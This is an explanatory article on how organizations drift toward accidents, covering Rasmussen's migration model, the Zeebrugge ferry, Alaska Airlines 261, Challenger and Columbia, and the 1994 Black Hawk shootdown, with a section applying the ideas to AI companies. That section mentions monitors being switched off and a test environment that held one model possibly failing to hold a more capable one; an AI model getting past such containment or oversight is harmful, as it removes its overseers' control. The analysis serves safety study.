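# Drift toward the boundary of safe performance in AI development and deployment

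## How safety researchers explain slow drift toward accidents

Drift occurs when an organization's practices gradually move toward conditions in which an accident can happen, without anyone deciding to accept that risk. Safety researchers developed the idea by studying disasters at sea, in the air, and in chemical and nuclear plants, where most of the people involved had been doing ordinary work under ordinary pressure. The idea also bears on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), where the question is whether a company can become less safe while each model it releases passes its tests.

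An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Model-level alignment is work to make a model itself pursue what its developers and users intend. A safeguard is anything, inside or outside a model, that prevents, detects or limits harm, such as a filter, a monitor, an isolated test environment or a human approval step. A deployer is a company or person that puts an AI model to use, whether or not they built it. A good evaluation gives information about the model, but much less about whether staff still read a monitor's alerts or whether a deployer has switched off the approval step because it was slow.

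The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave the most general account of how drift happens. Diane Vaughan's normalization of deviance and Scott Snook's practical drift each came from a close study of a single accident.

### Rasmussen's migration model

Rasmussen's group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous industrial plants. Because of what it found in accident records, the group soon began studying the operators, then the people who prepared the operators' work, and eventually managers and legislators. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that lists of errors and violations explain little about why accidents happen. Every job leaves people some freedom in how and when to do it, and no procedure can cover all local conditions, so in practice nobody follows the rules to the letter. Civil servants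 can even strike by working strictly according to the rules. After an accident, it is therefore easy to find somebody who broke a rule, and accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 percent of cases. Rasmussen wanted a model of the forces that shape behavior before the final error occurs.

The model starts from a space that contains all the possible ways of doing a piece of work. An organization's current way of working is a point in that space, and three boundaries enclose it:

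- Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the work costs more than the organization can afford.
- Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, the work demands more than the staff can or will give.
- Beyond the boundary of safe performance, normal variation in the work can cause an accident that nobody can undo. Rasmussen's own name for it is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance.

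The operating point moves constantly as local conditions change and people try other ways of doing things. Rasmussen compared these small variations to the Brownian movement of molecules in a gas. By themselves they would have no particular direction, but management creates a cost gradient by steadily preferring whatever is cheaper or faster. Staff find an effort gradient as they try different ways of working and learn which are easier. The two gradients lead away from economic failure and overwork, so the operating point will probably migrate systematically toward the remaining boundary, the limit of safe performance.

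Safety campaigns can create a counter-gradient, a pressure that moves an organization's operating point back from the boundary of safe performance. Rasmussen thought this worked only while the campaigns continued, because the pressure to economize is constant, and he expected the struggle for a good "safety culture" never to end.

Fear of an accident does not balance the other two pressures, partly because people get early warning of the other boundaries. Overspending shows up in the accounts, and overwork in the staff's complaints. The position of the safety boundary is uncertain, and *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), which applies the model to hospitals, points out that only accidents give unambiguous information about it. Organizations therefore settle on their own limit, which the paper calls the marginal boundary, some way short of where they believe the danger begins. When people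 notice that they have crossed it, they call the episode a near miss and quickly move back inside it.

The marginal boundary, which is the accepted limit on how an organization works, can move too. Crossing it usually does no harm and brings real savings, so organizations test it on purpose, which Cook and Rasmussen call "flirting with the margin." After enough harmless crossings, people treat what was once a near miss as routine, and the limit moves closer to the boundary of safe performance. A painful and well-publicized accident usually moves it back in one step. The safety margin, the distance between how an organization works now and the boundary of safe performance, can therefore shrink for years while everybody stays within the accepted limit.

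Risk in this model also depends on how far the operating point can jump. An organization that works close to the boundary but moves in small, controlled steps may be safer than one that works further away and makes large, sudden moves. Cook and Rasmussen describe a hospital in which patient A could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. Patient B was still in the recovery room because no intensive care bed was free. Patient C, who held that bed, was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was occupied by patient D, who was waiting for a relative to drive him home. If the hospital had had spare beds, a late relative would not have held up the other patients. It had removed its spare capacity to be more efficient, and it stayed in this state for about five weeks.

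### The Zeebrugge ferry disaster

Rasmussen's main example is the loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987. The ship had left harbor with its bow doors open, and as it neared the open sea, waves swept onto the car decks. The disaster killed 193 people, according to the British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*.

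Justice Barry Sheen, who led the formal investigation, named three crew members as sharing responsibility but laid the main fault on the ferry company's management. He said it suffered from a "disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'*. The UK P&I Club's *The capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise* reports that the company's ferries had left port with bow or stern doors open at least five times before, and that management heard of some of these incidents but the captains of its other ferries did not. The company's standing orders contained nothing about opening or closing the doors. The Herald's captain did not confirm that the ship was ready to sail, but all the ferry's previous captains had used the same system, and the company's senior captain had approved it.

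Rasmussen drew the Zeebrugge ferry accident as a tree of causes with branches in six areas: vessel design, harbor design, cargo management, passenger management, traffic scheduling and vessel operation. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded trucks and too many passengers all reduced the ship's stability. Managers had also transferred the ferry to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the docking procedure changed. Time pressure and the crew's working patterns encouraged unsafe shortcuts. Each decision maker was trying to keep costs down in one part of the business. An analyst with the whole tree can easily see how the branches combine, but nobody in the company could see the whole tree while doing their job.

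The two readings are compatible up to a point. A company that hears of ships sailing with open doors and does not warn its captains is careless by most people's standards. But Rasmussen claimed that replacing the careless people would not have been enough, because the same pressures would have acted on their successors, and that if one trigger had been removed, another would very likely have set off the accident later. A single accident cannot settle this claim, because it concerns events that did not happen. Rasmussen supported it with court reports from other disasters, including Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, all of which he interpreted as migration under competitive pressure.

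### Why defense in depth hides its own decay

Hazardous industries rely on defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Nuclear engineers developed the approach systematically from the start, because they could not learn from small-scale experiments. It can make accidents extremely rare, but it also hides errors, a weakness that Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, calls the "fallacy" of defense in depth. A driver in the Paris rush hour sees the effect of a slip at once and corrects it, but a technician who leaves one of several protective devices disabled sees no effect, because the others still work. The error stays latent, and an accident can follow once other errors defeat the remaining safeguards.

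Using several safeguards can hide their decay. Suppose three independent safeguards stand between a hazard and an accident, and each misses 1 hazard in 10. All three miss the same hazard with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If each weakens until it misses 2 in 10, that probability rises to 8 in 1,000. A hazard is then eight times as likely to cause an accident, but the safeguards still stop 992 hazards in 1,000, so the decay is hard to notice.

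The staff will probably not notice that the safeguards have weakened. With weakened safeguards, the chance that 50 hazards in a row pass without an accident is 0.992 to the 50th power, or about 67 percent. With sound safeguards, it is about 95 percent. An accident-free record over 50 hazards is therefore the most likely outcome in either state, and only weak evidence of which state the system is in. The weakened system's chance of an accident-free run falls below 5 percent only after more than 370 hazards.

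Checking the safeguards one by one is far quicker. Testing all three against each of the 50 hazards takes 150 checks, which will find about 15 misses in the sound system and about 30 in the weakened one. This is why Rasmussen wanted managers to look for latent errors directly. He expected that finding such errors sooner would improve safety more than making them less frequent.

The calculation also shows how risk can grow without anyone feeling responsible. A department that lets its safeguard slip from 1 miss in 10 to 2 in 10 only doubles the overall risk, provided the other two safeguards don't change. If all three departments let their safeguards slip for this reason, the risk grows eightfold. Real systems can be worse than the example, because the calculation is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If all three are weak in the same rushed weeks, they will miss together more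 often than multiplying their miss rates would predict.

Rasmussen concluded that a separate safety program will be the first to be cut when money is short, because an organization adapts to the results it can see and a successful safety program has no visible results. He also held that a plant's smooth running is necessary for safety but not sufficient, in reply to some in industry who argued that it was a good sign of safety.

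### Small steps at Alaska Airlines

Safety researchers often call the process Rasmussen described "drift into failure", a phrase from the accident researcher Sidney Dekker. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker defines it as a slow, incremental movement of a system's operations toward the edge of its safety envelope, under pressures of scarcity and competition. His example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80 airliner that crashed into the Pacific in 2000. The case is useful because the drift can be traced in recorded numbers.

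A long screw and a nut in the tail of an MD-80 set the angle of the horizontal stabilizer, which keeps the aircraft level. Without grease, the thread wears away, and if it fails, the pilots lose control. Airlines group lubrication with other maintenance tasks in scheduled inspections known as A, B and C checks. The time between lubrications grew as follows.

| Year | Schedule | Flight hours between lubrications |
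|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Manufacturer's recommendation for the earlier DC-9 | 300 to 350 |
| 1985 | Every second B check, at 350 hours each | 700 |
| 1987 | B checks move to 500 hours | 1,000 |
| 1988 | B checks end; every eighth A check, at 125 hours each | 1,000 |
| 1991 | A checks move to 150 hours | 1,200 |
| 1994 | A checks move to 200 hours | 1,600 |
| 1996 | Every eight months, with no limit on hours | About 2,550 |

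In 1987, 1991 and 1994, lubrication became less frequent only because the maintenance check that included it was scheduled less often. The inspection for thread wear also became less frequent, going from every 2,500 flight hours to about every 9,550. Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators supported the changes, and by Dekker's account nobody broke a rule. At the accident aircraft's last inspection, in 1997, the wear was exactly at the permitted limit. Six days later, after a second measurement showed less wear, the airline returned the plane to service with the old parts.

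Dekker attributes the steps to an imbalance in feedback. The saving from a longer interval is immediate and easy to measure, but nobody can measure how much safety is lost. A safe landing looks like proof that the change was harmless, and the new interval becomes the starting point for the next extension. Reporting systems do not catch this because staff report departures from normal practice. A mechanic who greased the screw at night through a small access panel, by the light of a head lamp, had no reason to report these conditions because the job was always done that way.

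The screw that investigators recovered from the sea floor also showed no sign of adequate lubrication at the previous service, and may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. This fits Rasmussen's picture rather well. Under the original schedule, one poor greasing would have left the thread dry for perhaps 600 or 700 hours, but by 2000 the same lapse left it dry for several thousand.

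### Simulating the drift

Rasmussen drew the migration model as a diagram, without equations. In 2021, Morrison and Wears published a system dynamics version of it in *Cognition, Technology and Work*. A system dynamics model simulates how quantities raise and lower one another through feedback loops. *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) explains how Morrison and Wears's model works and extends it to shipping companies.

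Morrison and Wears reduced the space to a single vertical scale, on which a higher operating point is safer, and merged the economic and workload boundaries into one efficiency boundary. Safety pressure moves the point up, efficiency pressure moves it down, and random excursions carry it below its usual level. The organization cannot see the safety boundary at the bottom and steers by a marginal boundary somewhat above it.

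Two self-reinforcing loops drive the drift. In the first, the operating point crosses the marginal boundary, no accident follows, and the organization lowers that boundary. The point is now further from the boundary, so safety pressure falls and the point sinks. In the second, the efficiency boundary follows the operating point down, because an organization that has worked at a lower cost without harm comes to expect that cost, and the pressure for efficiency grows again.

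The simulations reproduced the behavior Rasmussen had described in a variety of scenarios, including operation at very high risk of catastrophic failure. This confirms that the theory's assumptions are enough to produce drift, but does not show how many real organizations satisfy them.

Nizar and colleagues made workload a separate quantity again and split the organization into managers on shore and a crew at sea. In the model, crews under heavy workload take shortcuts, which move the operating point closer to danger than the managers believe. In one scenario the managers knew about only some of these shifts, while in the other they knew the true extent and set safety and efficiency pressure accordingly. Over 100 runs of each scenario, the company averaged 8.56 accidents in ten simulated years when managers had partial knowledge and 4.99 when they had full knowledge, or 42 percent fewer.

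The simulation begins in balance, and the uninformed company averaged 0.40 accidents in a one-year run, about half the 0.86 a year it averaged over ten years. All the quantities are dimensionless and rest on assumptions, so only the direction of these results deserves weight.

### Added margins and visible boundaries

Rasmussen doubted that a wider safety margin would last, because people adapt to protection and may use it up. Traffic researchers had found such compensation after anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths were introduced. One explanation, risk homeostasis, holds that people try to keep the risk they perceive at a constant level. Rasmussen preferred a simpler explanation, that people adjust to how the car or machine responds and work near the point where they feel control slipping, without estimating the risk.

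Compensation can leave people worse off than before. Suppose a new device lets operators go further before they lose control, but makes the loss more sudden when it comes. If they move up to the new limit, their safety depends on whether they can recover from a mistake there, and the device has made recovery harder. Rasmussen called compensation frequent but did not show that it always cancels the whole benefit, and the examples concern people who can feel the limit for themselves. When nobody can feel the limit, as with the stabilizer screw, cost-cutting removes the margin.

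Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to find the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible to the people who work near them, and give those people a chance to learn how to cope there. Working close to a known boundary could be safer and cheaper than relying on a large margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure. In a power plant, this would mean checking throughout the plant's life that the assumptions behind the original safety analysis still hold. Rasmussen imagined computer systems that would alert managers when a decision violated one of these assumptions and show a running index of safety.

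This idea is hard to put into practice. In *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, Krasnovsky (2026) examines the problem for software systems, where many useful measurements, such as how effort is divided among tasks, are shares of a whole. When one share rises, another has to fall, and standard anomaly detection methods can flag a harmless trade-off as a growing risk. The system's parts also change so often that a monitoring scheme may be out of date before the rare event it was meant to predict occurs.

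### The boundaries in an AI company

Rasmussen's model is still in use. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) treats it as one of two leading accident models for complex systems. In a 2024 conference talk, *Defence at the Boundary of Acceptable Performance*, Hatch applied it to the engineers who keep large technology companies' services running. The elements of the model are also present in an AI company.

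| Migration model | AI company |
|---|---|
| Boundary of economic failure | The company loses customers or investors to rivals and can no longer pay for its computing |
| Boundary of unacceptable workload | Engineers, testers and reviewers cannot keep up with the flow of new models, alerts and requests for approval |
| Boundary of safe performance | A routine slip, such as a wrong setting or an unread alert, can lead to harm that nobody can reverse |
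| Cost gradient | Release dates, revenue targets, limits on the time and computing available for tests |
| Effort gradient | Staff reuse old test results, or approve a model's actions without reading them |
| Local variation | One team shortens a test for a minor update; another turns a monitor off for an experiment |
| Counter-gradient | Safety teams, outside testers, regulators, bad publicity after an incident |
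| Marginal boundary | The safety framework, a company's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release |

Every movement in this table could happen without the models getting worse. A company could release a series of models, each as well behaved as the last, while testing time fell and reviewers skimmed more of what they approved. Some causes of an accident would also lie outside the company, as they did at Zeebrugge, where truckers and harbor designers had a part. Deployers choose how much access to give a model and how closely to watch it, and the developer may know little about those choices.

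Rasmussen's remedy is also harder to apply at an AI company than at a ferry line or a power plant. A plant's safety analysis can stay valid for years because the plant changes little. An AI company replaces its models, the hazardous part of its system, every few months, often with more capable ones. An isolated test environment that held one model securely may not hold the next, so the boundary of safe performance can move toward the company even when its staff work exactly as they did before.

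## The Challenger launch decision and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew members. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the loss to a joint in the right booster rocket, whose seals had failed to hold back hot gas. NASA engineers had warned about the joint since 1977, and inspectors had been finding damaged seals since 1981. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, reviewed the damage and kept flying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process behind those reviews the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing bad has followed.

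### What the seals had to do

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary as backup, sealed the gap at each joint, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. NASA also required in 1977 that such systems be fail-safe, so that the shuttle could suffer one failure and still complete its mission safely. The original standard was therefore that the rings would not burn and that the backup would work.

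A 1977 test cast doubt on the backup before the shuttle first flew. Thiokol pressurized a case with water, and the metal at the joint bent apart by up to 0.052 inches, although the designers had expected the pressure to close the gap. Thiokol thought the movement would cause no significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that year that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. In a memo he drafted in 1978, he warned of "catastrophic failure." The Commission found no sign that his superiors replied to it or to a second memo a year later.

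In 1980 NASA classified the joint as 1R, where the R stands for redundancy, meaning a working backup. The same entry stated that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the motor passed 40 percent of its maximum pressure. Marshall removed the R in December 1982, after more tests. The joint no longer met the fail-safe requirement, so NASA headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Glynn Lunney, a manager involved in the approval, later testified that he had still expected the backup to work in most cases. Some Thiokol and Marshall documents still described the joint as 1R long afterward.

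### How the limit moved

The other half of the standard, that gas should not burn the rings, gave way flight by flight.

| Launch | What inspectors found | How NASA and Thiokol treated it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | The review for the next flight did not mention it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Acceptable, because the calculated maximum was 0.090 inches and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a laboratory test |
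| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, with joints at 53°F, soot behind primary rings and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a joint at the rocket nozzle, a primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; the secondary ring had lost 0.032 inches | A formal constraint on launches, which the booster manager waived for each later flight |

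Reviewers had originally expected that gas would not reach the rings. After the 1984 decision, they asked how much of a ring the gas could burn away. The margin between the predicted damage and the tested limit was about 5 percent. The prediction also held only if the primary ring sealed, and in April 1985 a primary ring failed to seal.

Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, had an explanation for that failure. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to check for leaks. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty could hold the air back and hide a bad ring, so NASA raised the pressure in the nozzle joints to 200. Both organizations knew that the air also blew holes in the putty protecting the rings, and that jets of hot gas came through those holes and burned the rings. Nozzle joints were damaged on 12 percent of flights at the original pressure, 56 percent at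 100 pounds, and 88 percent at 200.

At a hearing, Mulloy agreed with a Commission member's suggestion that his criteria for flight had loosened as the observed erosion grew, and that he had waived the limit when erosion passed the expected maximum.

The main difference from Rasmussen's migration model is that in the normalization of deviance, the accepted standard moves too. In Rasmussen's model, cost and effort push practice toward danger while the written standard can stay where it was, so comparing the two reveals a gap. A reviewer in 1985 who checked a burned ring against the current limits would usually have found it within them. The reviewer would have had to go back to the original design to see that the rings should not have burned at all. Cook and Rasmussen's marginal boundary, which creeps toward danger after harmless crossings, is a similar idea. Vaughan's account adds that engineers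 moved the limit openly, through calculations, laboratory tests and signed reviews.

### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. A booster joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. In 1985, Thiokol had tested how well a compressed O-ring followed the metal as a joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

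In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the joints below 53°F. According to testimony to the Commission, George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had examined the damaged seals, could not quantify the danger. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

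Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk off the call, and their discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation, and when a Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke.

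Boisjoly and Lund both testified that the burden of proof switched that night. In earlier reviews, Thiokol had to show that the boosters were ready. Now it had to show that they would fail, which it could not do because no joint had yet failed completely. Inconclusive data stop a launch when engineers have to prove safety but allow it when they have to prove danger.

Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the senior officials responsible for the launch, did not hear about the dispute. Mulloy thought it should be resolved at his own level, since no launch rule covered joint temperature. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. The joint temperature at launch was about 31°F.

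### Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued against the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) discusses this idea as the "amoral calculator" model, in which a manager breaks a rule whenever the expected gain is larger than the expected penalty. Some cases do look like this, such as when Ford executives weighed the cost of redesigning the Pinto against a dollar value for the deaths the car would cause. But researchers had seldom tested the model, and one study of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. The distinction matters for prevention because the threat of punishment may deter a manager who calculates this way but will do little to deter one who sincerely believes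 the launch is safe.

Vaughan's own explanation has three parts, which Vaughan, in *System Effects*, later applied to both of NASA's shuttle accidents.

She calls one part the production of culture. Decision by decision, the people working on the boosters built up a shared belief that the erosion was no threat. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle and came back from every flight with something wrong, so damaged rings did not stand out as they do in hindsight. Some warnings were mixed, as in late 1984, when two flights without damage followed one with several burned rings. Others were weak because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Thiokol, for example, described the cold before the January 1985 launch as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. By the middle of 1985 damage was routine, and engineers took its regularity as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

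The culture of production came from outside the work group. NASA had begun with a purely technical culture, but political bargains and tight budgets had added schedules, cost targets and paperwork. Managers still stopped flights for an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a long study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Following procedure also made it easier to keep flying, because people who had obeyed every rule felt that they had done all they could for safety.

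Structural secrecy occurs when division of labor and hierarchy keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. NASA reviewed each flight at four levels, but the upper levels relied on the booster team's analysis. After the cold launch of January 1985, an 18-page briefing mentioned that low temperature made leaks more likely. The version that reached the top-level review was a single chart that didn't mention temperature. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for their funding and authority, and its outside safety panel visited too rarely to notice much that engineers had not already marked as serious.

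The parts depend on one another. Without the pressure to keep flying, the engineers might have had time to question their belief. Someone higher up might also have questioned it if given better information.

### What 24 safe flights proved

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, Mulloy's 24 successful flights excluded only loss risks above about 12 percent per flight, or roughly one loss in every eight or nine launches. If every flight has the same independent chance p of ending in a loss, the chance of 24 flights without a loss is (1 − p)^24, which equals 5 percent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 11.7 percent. The twenty-fourth flight lowered the upper bound on the risk from 12.2 to 11.7 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent would have taken 299 flights without a loss.

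Even this is too generous, because the calculation treats the next flight as similar to the earlier ones, none of which had launched with joints anywhere near 31°F.

Seal damage on earlier flights was better evidence of the risk than the shuttle's safe returns. On the eve of the launch, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged seals, which ranged from 53 to 75°F and showed no pattern. The Commission also included the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between cases, compared with three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

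Experiments suggest that this mistake is common. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants data on possible failures but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and chose the riskier option more often, although a near miss is, if anything, evidence of danger.

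The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a follow-up study by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, in which people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but were more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost occurred. People interpreted the April 1985 flight in both ways at the time. Mulloy blamed a faulty leak test, which NASA could correct. Boisjoly wrote to his management that the same failure in a joint between cases could destroy a shuttle, and that whether the joint held would be a "jump ball."

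In 2023, Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of the normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which applies the idea to AI companies, reports that the review found consistent evidence of it in every sector. This is good evidence that the process is not unique to NASA. It does not show how often the process occurs, because researchers usually look for normalization where something has already gone wrong, and organizations that noticed a problem and fixed it leave less to study.

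### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, on February 1, 2003. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and punctured the left wing, and hot gas entered through the hole when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) recounts that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission and that NASA had repeatedly accepted the risk without a proper hazard analysis. Engineers asked for satellite pictures of the wing while *Columbia* was in orbit, but managers refused because they had already classified foam damage as a repair job for after the landing.

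The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the organizational causes of the *Challenger* accident had never been fixed. NASA had created a central safety office after 1986, but without the direct authority over safety work that the Presidential Commission had asked for. Safety staff at the space centers still got their funding from the programs they were checking. Later budget decisions by the White House and Congress undid other improvements.

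The match with *Challenger* is striking, and Vaughan had predicted another accident in the last paragraph of her book. But the match is not fully independent confirmation of her theory, because she worked on the board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report.

### Disputes over responsibility

Critics of Vaughan's account object that it makes the disaster look as if nobody could have acted differently and so nobody is to blame. The Presidential Commission was much harder on individuals. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission found that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and had failed to prevent a predictable accident. Vaughan does not treat such accidents as inevitable, arguing in *System Effects* that a slow slide gives people more chances to step in and that structure influences choices without fully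 determining them.

Many of the people closest to the seals never accepted the damage as normal, which is a harder problem for the theory. Ray objected in 1977, and Boisjoly asked for a dedicated repair team in July 1985. That October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a report on the repair effort with the word "HELP!" He later testified that he had wanted to stop shipping motors but had not told the right people. Managers' power over engineers is a better explanation than shared belief for why these warnings failed, and Vaughan's later work gives that power more weight.

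The evidence on secrecy is mixed as well. Vaughan holds that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring erosion and that the agency's structure hid only how serious it was. A briefing at headquarters in August 1985 described the damage in detail. Yet the chief of the astronaut office, John Young, called the O-ring seal "the secret seal." Senior officials also did not know that Mulloy had imposed a launch constraint and then waived it six times before *Challenger*'s last flight. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the Commission found that the readiness reviews for that flight did not mention the O-rings.

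The theory also explains the years before the launch better than it explains the night before. By 1985, NASA in practice accepted an anomaly if it fell within earlier experience. A launch at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than any before it, failed even that relaxed test, and the engineers said so. Years of accepting damage help explain why managers found the warning unconvincing, but the managers still had to overrule it.

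## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown and practical drift

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and the crew of a US radar aircraft was in radio contact with both flights. In Iraq, each unit had developed its own way of working while the written rules hardly changed, whereas engineers and managers at NASA had loosened the limit on seal damage openly, in signed reviews.

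Scott Snook, a US Army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire, called this practical drift. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), he defined it as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure."

### How the fighters came to fire

The United States and its allies began Operation Provide Comfort in 1991 to protect Kurdish refugees, and banned Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. Fighters patrolled this no-fly zone from Incirlik in Turkey. Army helicopters from another Turkish base, Diyarbakir, carried people and supplies to Zakhu, a town just inside Iraq. An AWACS radar aircraft had one controller for flights heading to the zone and another for flights inside it. An officer on board, here called the airborne commander, represented the operation's leaders.

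Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* reconstructs the morning. The Black Hawks entered the zone about an hour before the fighters, landed at Zakhu, and then left for Irbil, a town deep inside the zone. The pilots told the en route controller they were going to "Lima." The controller did not know this meant Irbil and assumed they would stay near the border. Mountains then blocked the helicopters' signals, and the symbol marking them as helicopters vanished from the radar screens. A surveillance officer put an arrow at their last known position on the screen of the senior director, who did not respond. The arrow disappeared after 60 seconds.

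The F-15s had orders to search the zone for hostile aircraft. Before they entered, the airborne commander told the lead pilot that nothing relevant had changed since the morning briefing. Two minutes after entering, the pilot picked up a slow, low-flying aircraft on radar. His electronic identification system got no friendly reply in one mode and only a brief one in another. The AWACS controllers first told him they saw nothing there. They later said they did see something, but they never told him it might be friendly.

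The lead pilot flew past at more than 500 miles an hour, looked at the two helicopters for three or four seconds, and identified them as Iraqi Hinds. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks that made them look more like Hinds, and his training pictures showed Black Hawks from the ground and without the tanks. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two," which the lead pilot took as agreement. The wingman later testified that he had only meant that he saw two helicopters. The pilots fired about seven minutes after the first radar contact.

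Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that an official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, records that the military investigated 14 officers for possible offenses. Only the AWACS senior director faced a court-martial, which acquitted him.

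### What each unit did instead of the written procedure

A standing order set the rules for flying in the zone, and a daily order listed each day's flights, radio frequencies and identification codes. Leveson et al. and GAO describe several ways practice differed from these rules.

| Written procedure | Local practice | Why it made sense to the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters search the zone before anyone else enters | Black Hawks flew to Zakhu before the search | They made the trip almost daily and had an official exception |
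| Aircraft change to a separate radio frequency inside the zone | Black Hawks stayed on the en route frequency | They lacked the fighters' jam-resistant radios, and the operation's commander had heard the practice described as a safety measure |
| Aircraft change their identification code inside the zone | Black Hawks kept the outside code | The pilots did not know about the second code, and nobody had corrected them |
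| The en route controller hands over each aircraft at the border | The en route controller kept the helicopters | They usually went only a few miles in, so two handovers per trip probably seemed wasteful |
| The daily order gives flight times | The order listed helicopter flights "as required" | Army missions changed with each day's needs |
| Pilots report an unidentified aircraft to the airborne commander | F-15 pilots spoke only to the controllers, perhaps routinely | They could expect the airborne commander to be listening |

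Superiors had approved some of these practices, but nobody made sure that the other units knew. The F-15 pilots had not heard that helicopters could enter before the search. Their radios had a plain mode for talking to aircraft without the new equipment. The standing order listed the aircraft types that required that mode but left out Black Hawks. The leader of an F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopter schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low. The F-15s flew no low missions, so their squadron leader had less reason to ask.

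The operation's leaders had expected practice to drift from what crews learned in the United States, so they sent experienced instructors on each new AWACS crew's first flight to explain how things were really done. The April 14 flight was one of these, but one instructor was on a break in the galley and another was in the rest area, where he read and napped. Even attentive instructors might not have restored the written procedures, since their job was to teach the local ones.

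### Snook's four states

*Practical drift and writing safety rules* (Leemann, 2011) summarizes Snook's theory, which describes an organization along two dimensions. The first is coupling, or how much units depend on one another. One unit's actions affect the others weakly, rarely or slowly in a loosely coupled organization, but directly in a tightly coupled one, because there is no slack between units. The second dimension is whether written rules or the demands of the immediate task guide people's actions. Together, the dimensions give four states.

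| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules guide action** | Designed (stable) | Engineered (unstable) |
| **The task guides action** | Failed (unstable) | Applied (stable) |

A system moves through four states in order: designed, engineered, applied and failed. A state is stable when the way people act suits how much they depend on one another.

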